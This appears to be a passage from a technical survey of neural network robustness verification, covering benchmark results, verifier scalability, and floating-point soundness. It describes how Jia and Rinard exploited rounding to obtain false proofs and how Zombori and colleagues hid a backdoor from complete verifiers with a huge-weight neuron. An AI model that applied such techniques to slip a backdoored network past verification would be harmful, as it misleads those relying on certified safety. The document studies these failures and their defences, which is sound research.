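| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 5.7% |
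| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.6% |

Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the 60,000 cases. The competition used only 60 of them. Kaulen drew ten from each network: two that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN had therefore solved 42 of the 60 before the competition. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, it solved 38, or 63.3%. That score mostly reflects the mix of easy and hard cases, and a different mix from the same networks could have produced a score near 95% or near zero.

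Choosing cases by α,β-CROWN's running time may also put other tools at a disadvantage, because a case that α,β-CROWN settles in five seconds may be hard for a tool that uses a different method.

The results on the full test sets are more informative about scale. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255, the standard one is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of images, and the wide one on between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its verified accuracy is almost six points lower. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

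At 8/255 the verifier timed out far less often, although the perturbation set is much larger, presumably because training had kept the bounds tight.

### Very large networks with very small perturbation sets

The competition also includes VGG-16, a classifier for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. It has 138 million parameters, and its standard design has about 13.6 million ReLUs, more than 2,000 times as many as the small CIFAR-10 network. A verifier that solves instances on VGG-16 seems to scale far beyond CIFAR-10 networks.

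However, the properties Stanley Bak included when he proposed the benchmark range from changes to a single randomly chosen pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and a single pixel lies within at most nine positions of each filter. Changing one pixel can therefore affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million ReLUs in that layer. The others receive the same input as before, so they are stable. The effect spreads to more ReLUs in later layers.

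When only a few input values may change, a verifier can also split the input, which is impractical for a whole CIFAR-10 image. Dividing the range of one colour value into a thousand pieces creates only a thousand subproblems. A proof for VGG-16 in which only one pixel may change is therefore weak evidence that the verifier could handle a much smaller network when every pixel may change.

ReluSplitter approaches the problem from the other side, by making a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen designed it because many older benchmarks had become too easy or remained too hard to distinguish between tools. It rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable. For example, if a ReLU is always active, its output equals its pre-activation z, and for any constant c

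z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z).

If c lies strictly inside the range of z, both new ReLUs are unstable. The network keeps the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples, but a verifier may need to split two more ReLUs. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on how it computes its output as well as on the output itself.

### Verifiers with different strengths

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested whether the top-ranked verifier solves everything the other tools solve and more. It compared eight complete verifiers, five that run on CPUs and three that run on GPUs, on 38 CIFAR-10 and 41 MNIST networks from earlier work, with 100 images per network. The main analysis set epsilon at 0.012, or about 3/255. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

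König ran all the tools with their default settings, as someone without expert knowledge would. In the competition, developers can adapt their tools to each benchmark.

On the CIFAR-10 networks that use only ReLUs, at least one of the three GPU verifiers (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB) solved 2,364 of 2,500 instances, but only 1,048 were solved by all three. At least one of the five CPU verifiers solved 972 instances, but none was solved by all five.

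A single weak tool would also keep the number of instances solved by every tool low, so these figures alone do not prove that the tools complement one another. König therefore also measured how many instances each tool adds to those solved by a group of others. Suppose one tool solves instances 1, 2 and 3, and another solves 3 and 4. The first adds two instances to what the second solves, and the second adds one, so running both solves more than running the first alone. By this kind of measure, König found that the leading verifiers strongly complement one another. The 2022 competition results showed the same pattern on fully connected networks, where nnenum and a tool called PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other did not.

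Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances that at least one GPU verifier solved, König counts 2,262 with counterexamples and only 102 with robustness proofs. The three tools had no proof in common. This fits the claim that the tools have different strengths, but 102 proofs across 25 networks is a small sample, and default settings may have limited some tools.

Running several verifiers on the same problem could settle more images than running the best one for the same total time. The ranking does not measure this because it scores each tool separately.

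### A rule of thumb from 2022

In their 2022 survey of certified robustness, Li and colleagues estimated that a complete verifier could handle roughly 100,000 neurons if the network had been trained for certification, and otherwise roughly 10,000 neurons in six layers. They listed CIFAR-10 as the largest dataset that complete methods had reached, while some incomplete methods had reached TinyImageNet.

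The figure of 100,000 ReLUs now looks too low for networks with certified training. Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 networks presumably have the usual seven-layer design with 229,888 ReLUs. At 2/255, α,β-CROWN settled more than 92% of the correctly classified images, and at 8/255 nearly 98%. It also settled more than 90% of them on both TinyImageNet networks, so complete verifiers are no longer limited to CIFAR-10.

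There is no sharp limit at 230,000 ReLUs either. At 2/255, widening the network doubled the share of timeouts, but the verifier still gave an answer for five out of six correctly classified images. At 8/255, widening it did not change the share of timeouts.

The competition provides little evidence on the other half of the rule, because its large CIFAR-100 and seven-layer networks all had certified training. The earlier results on adversarially trained networks suggest that 10,000 ReLUs is still roughly right at small epsilon, since verifiers left large gaps on CNN-B-Adv (16,634 ReLUs) and ResNet8-A (11,364 ReLUs).

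The rule's main weakness is that it leaves out epsilon. On Liu and colleagues' small adversarially trained network, which is well within the rule's limit, α,β-CROWN verified about half the images at an epsilon of 2/255 but almost none at 8/255.

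## Rounding errors and the reliability of a proof

A verifier proves properties of a network that computes with real numbers, but the network that runs on a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. Most verifiers also round their own calculations. Either kind of rounding can make a proof wrong, and so can a programming mistake.

### How the order of addition changes a sign

Computers usually store network weights in a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant decimal digits. A 64-bit format keeps about sixteen. A made-up format with three digits shows the problem more easily. Suppose a ReLU's pre-activation is the sum

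100 + 0.4 − 100 − 0.2,

which is exactly 0.2, so the ReLU is active. A computer that adds from left to right gets 100.4 first and rounds it to 100. Subtracting 100 leaves 0, and the final result is −0.2, so the ReLU outputs zero. If the computer adds 100 and −100 first, it gets the correct 0.2. The same thing happens in the 32-bit format if 100 million replaces 100.

In an ordinary network the terms are closer in size and the errors are much smaller. Rounding a number between 0.5 and 1 to 32 bits changes it by at most 0.00000003. But a CIFAR-10 network rounds millions of times, and different programs do the arithmetic in different orders. The same weights can therefore give slightly different scores on a CPU and a GPU, and a proof about real numbers does not strictly apply to either.

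### Misclassified images inside a proved set

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these small differences can produce false proofs. They used the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST with 4,804 ReLUs and one for CIFAR-10 with 6,244. Both were trained adversarially with the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues. Epsilon was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

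The search starts from a photograph the verifier has proved robust and dims it by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. It looks for a factor at which the verifier still reports a proof, but at which lowering the factor by 0.0000001 makes the proof fail. The smallest margin around the dimmed photograph is then very close to zero. Next, the search raises the margin the verifier must prove until the verifier returns an image that falls short of it. Finally, the search makes up to 1,000 rounds of tiny random changes to that image, staying within epsilon of the dimmed photograph, until the running network misclassifies it.

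Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 images the search succeeded on.

| Method for convolutions | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

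The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. In total, the search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Many of the failures occurred because the verifier ran out of time before the search found an image with a small enough margin.

The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the running network's margin on the image from the verifier was below 0.00000083. In 18 of them the margin was already negative, so the random changes were unnecessary. The largest margin from which the search reached a misclassification was 0.00032. Rounding may not explain all of that drop, since after a timeout the starting image may not have had the smallest margin.

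Looser bounds gave some protection against false proofs. An incomplete verifier's bound usually lies well below the true margin, so a small error in the bound rarely produces a false proof. CROWN, the incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust. It proved none of the dimmed images robust, whereas the complete verifier reported proofs for all of them.

### A network built to mislead the verifier

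An attacker who can choose the weights doesn't need a margin near zero. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network around one neuron whose pre-activation is

ω·B − ω + 1,

where ω is a huge weight such as 10^17 and B is the output of an earlier ReLU. B equals 1 for half of the input range, and there the exact sum is 1. The running network adds the constant 1 last and gets the right answer. If the verifier's solver adds it to ω first, 64-bit rounding loses it and the result is 0. The verifier then concludes that the neuron is never active and that the network always predicts the same class.

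Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 combinations of weights with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and the verifier gave the wrong answer every time. A single large weight is easy to notice, so they also replaced it with smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers that multiply to the same value. With 20 layers, a product of 2^54 needs weights of only about 6.5 each. The verifier still failed on more than 92% of these networks when the product was 2^54, and on all of them when it was larger.

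They then used the neuron as a switch for a backdoor in the 4,804-ReLU MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its prediction to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every test image, so an attacker with an epsilon of 0.1 can always turn the backdoor on. The true adversarial error was therefore 100%, but the verifier reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

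A PGD attack found adversarial examples for more than 30% of the images, which would have exposed the false proofs. But when the backdoor depended on a pattern of nine pixels, PGD found no more adversarial examples than it did on the original network.

Zombori and colleagues also ran quick tests on other verifiers. On the network with the backdoor, nnenum wrongly reported 180 of 980 images as safe, and Neurify did so for all 1,000 it processed, though a bug in its code may have contributed. ReluVal, which rounds its intervals outwards, correctly handled the simple network but could not process the convolutional one.

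Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification, so that the two huge weights no longer cancel exactly. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the verifier can detect it. In one such network, the verifier found it for 98.3% of the test images. The changes had no measurable effect on the original network's accuracy. The defence takes little computation, but it targets this particular attack, and the team expects that others are possible.

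### Do these errors matter in practice?

For ordinary networks and photographs, the evidence mostly suggests that rounding matters only when the smallest margin is very close to zero, which rarely happens. Jia and Rinard had to tune the brightness of each photograph to within one part in ten million. If the smallest margins of robust images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one image in a million would have a margin below 0.000001. Errors of this size would then have almost no effect on a verified accuracy measured on 10,000 test images.

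Branch and bound often stops at a bound barely above zero. But the relaxation is usually still loose then, so the true margin in the subproblem is probably larger than the bound.

The reply fails if the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat. The neuron in the backdoored network outputs either 0 or 1, and the scores change by large amounts. Requiring a minimum margin would not help much either, because an attacker can increase the margin by multiplying all the scores. Jia and Rinard built a network for which even CROWN gave a wrong result, with a final score difference of about 0.0000001, and noted that multiplying the scores by ten million would make the difference look normal. They also reject verifying at an epsilon of 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because the error is not guaranteed to be smaller than the gap.

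### Planted counterexamples and competition results

Programming mistakes can also produce false proofs, which are hard to detect when no other tool can find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 26 small networks trained to have 206 hidden counterexamples. Training makes each network misclassify chosen points by a small margin and classify everything else nearby correctly. The benchmark keeps only the points that strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, fail to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong.

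Three verifiers reported such proofs within the 100-second limit. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small blocks of values with their means. With ReLU splitting, they gave wrong answers for all ten counterexamples planted in those networks. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, whose code treated the blocks as if they never overlapped or left gaps. The developers have since fixed the error.

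The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 counterexamples in three networks, one with a smooth activation function and two transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither supports the transformers.

None of the tools gave a false proof on the 16 plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, which contain 137 of the planted counterexamples. This is reassuring for CIFAR-10 results, which mostly come from networks with these layers. But the test networks have at most 75 inputs, and a tool that times out can't give a wrong answer. Timeouts alone probably don't explain why α,β-CROWN gave no false proofs on the networks with one convolutional layer, since it proved 45% of the problems without planted counterexamples there.

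The competition has also recorded false proofs. In 2023, Marabou reported every instance of a transformer benchmark as proved, but the organisers later found these results unsound because of problems with an external solver. No tool had found a counterexample on that benchmark, so comparing the tools' answers could not reveal the error.

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every input to lie exactly within the set and checked the scores by running each input through a fixed version of a standard program. A counterexample that violated the property only after allowing an error of 0.0001 in the scores still earned full points, but it could not cause another tool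 to be penalized for proving the property. That tolerance is about 120 times the margin below which Jia and Rinard's search always succeeded.

### Rounding outwards

A verifier can protect its proofs by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the three-digit example, 100 + 0.4 becomes a range of 100 to 101. Subtracting 100 gives 0 to 1, and subtracting 0.2 gives −0.2 to 0.8. This range contains both the exact result of 0.2 and the wrongly rounded −0.2, so the bounds are safe. However, the verifier has to treat a stable ReLU as unstable.

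On an ordinary network, outward rounding should lose little precision and turn few stable ReLUs into unstable ones. A standard worst-case estimate of the rounding error in a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic is n × 0.00000006 times the sum of the products' absolute values. For a first-layer neuron with 48 inputs between 0 and 1, this is at most 0.000003 times the sum of the absolute weights. An epsilon of 2/255 can move the same pre-activation by 0.0078 times that sum, or about 2,700 times as much. The factor n × 0.00000006 grows with the number of inputs, but it is still only about 0.0001 for 2,048 inputs.

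Applying sound rounding everywhere is harder. In the description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is floating-point sound and complete on ReLU networks. PyRAT ranks among the top three tools in the competition, so sound rounding does not prevent a verifier from competing on large networks. The tools also use different bounds and search methods, so their scores do not show how much sound rounding reduces performance.

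One sound component may not make the whole verifier sound. DeepPoly's developers claim it accounts for rounding, but when Zombori and colleagues ran it together with a mixed-integer solver, the combination wrongly reported 33 of 980 images as safe. Some solvers round conservatively, and Jia and Rinard consider them more practical than exact solvers. Even with such a solver, the bounds must allow for how the running network computes its sums. Switching to Winograd convolutions or a lower-precision chip could invalidate the proof.

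### Exact arithmetic and whole-number networks

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding in the verifier by storing every number in full, but the numbers quickly become long. A 32-bit value has 24 significant binary digits, and multiplying it by a weight can add another 24. After the four weighted layers of the small CIFAR-10 network, a single product can have 120 binary digits, and sums add more. Solving linear programs exactly takes much more work than running the network once.

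Jia and Rinard reported that existing exact mixed-integer solvers performed poorly and that nobody had yet applied them to neural networks. Tjeng and colleagues had already handled a network with 107,496 ReLUs using a solver that rounds. An exact proof would also require exact bounds l and u, and it would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no common deep learning library offers.

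Developers can also change the network so that rounding never occurs. If all weights and activations are whole numbers and every sum stays below about 16 million, 32-bit floating-point addition is exact in any order, so a proof about the ideal network also holds for the running one. Binarised networks are an extreme case, since their weights and activations take only two values, and complete verifiers for them can be fully sound. However, developers must then train a different kind of network, and researchers know less about how to make such networks robust.

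### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof that a simpler program can check. In the earlier one-input example, one branch makes ReLU A inactive and ReLU B active, which requires x ≤ 0 and 0.5 − x ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0.5 ≤ 0, so no input belongs to the branch. The certificate for this branch is the pair of multipliers 1 and 1. The checker only needs to add the inequalities, which it can do exactly regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers. A full proof lists the splits and a set of multipliers for every final branch.

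Omri Isac and others added checkable proof certificates to Marabou in 2022. They tested it on the 300-ReLU aircraft collision-avoidance networks and reported that it nearly always produced a valid certificate with little extra work. NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on checkable proofs. Certificates account for only part of the drop from 107,496 ReLUs to 300, because Marabou's approach is much slower than GPU methods on image networks even without them.

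Proof size could still make checking difficult on CIFAR-10. β-CROWN examined an average of 208,018 subproblems per problem on the Base network, about half of them final branches. Storing one 32-bit slope for each of roughly 1,300 unstable ReLUs in every final branch would take about 540 megabytes, not counting the data needed to check the bounds l and u. The checker would also have to recompute a bound for every branch without the fast but inexact arithmetic that made the search possible.

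Checking a certificate would catch many mistakes in a verifier's search, as long as the checker represents the network correctly. It would not account for rounding errors that occur when the network runs unless the checker's bounds include them.
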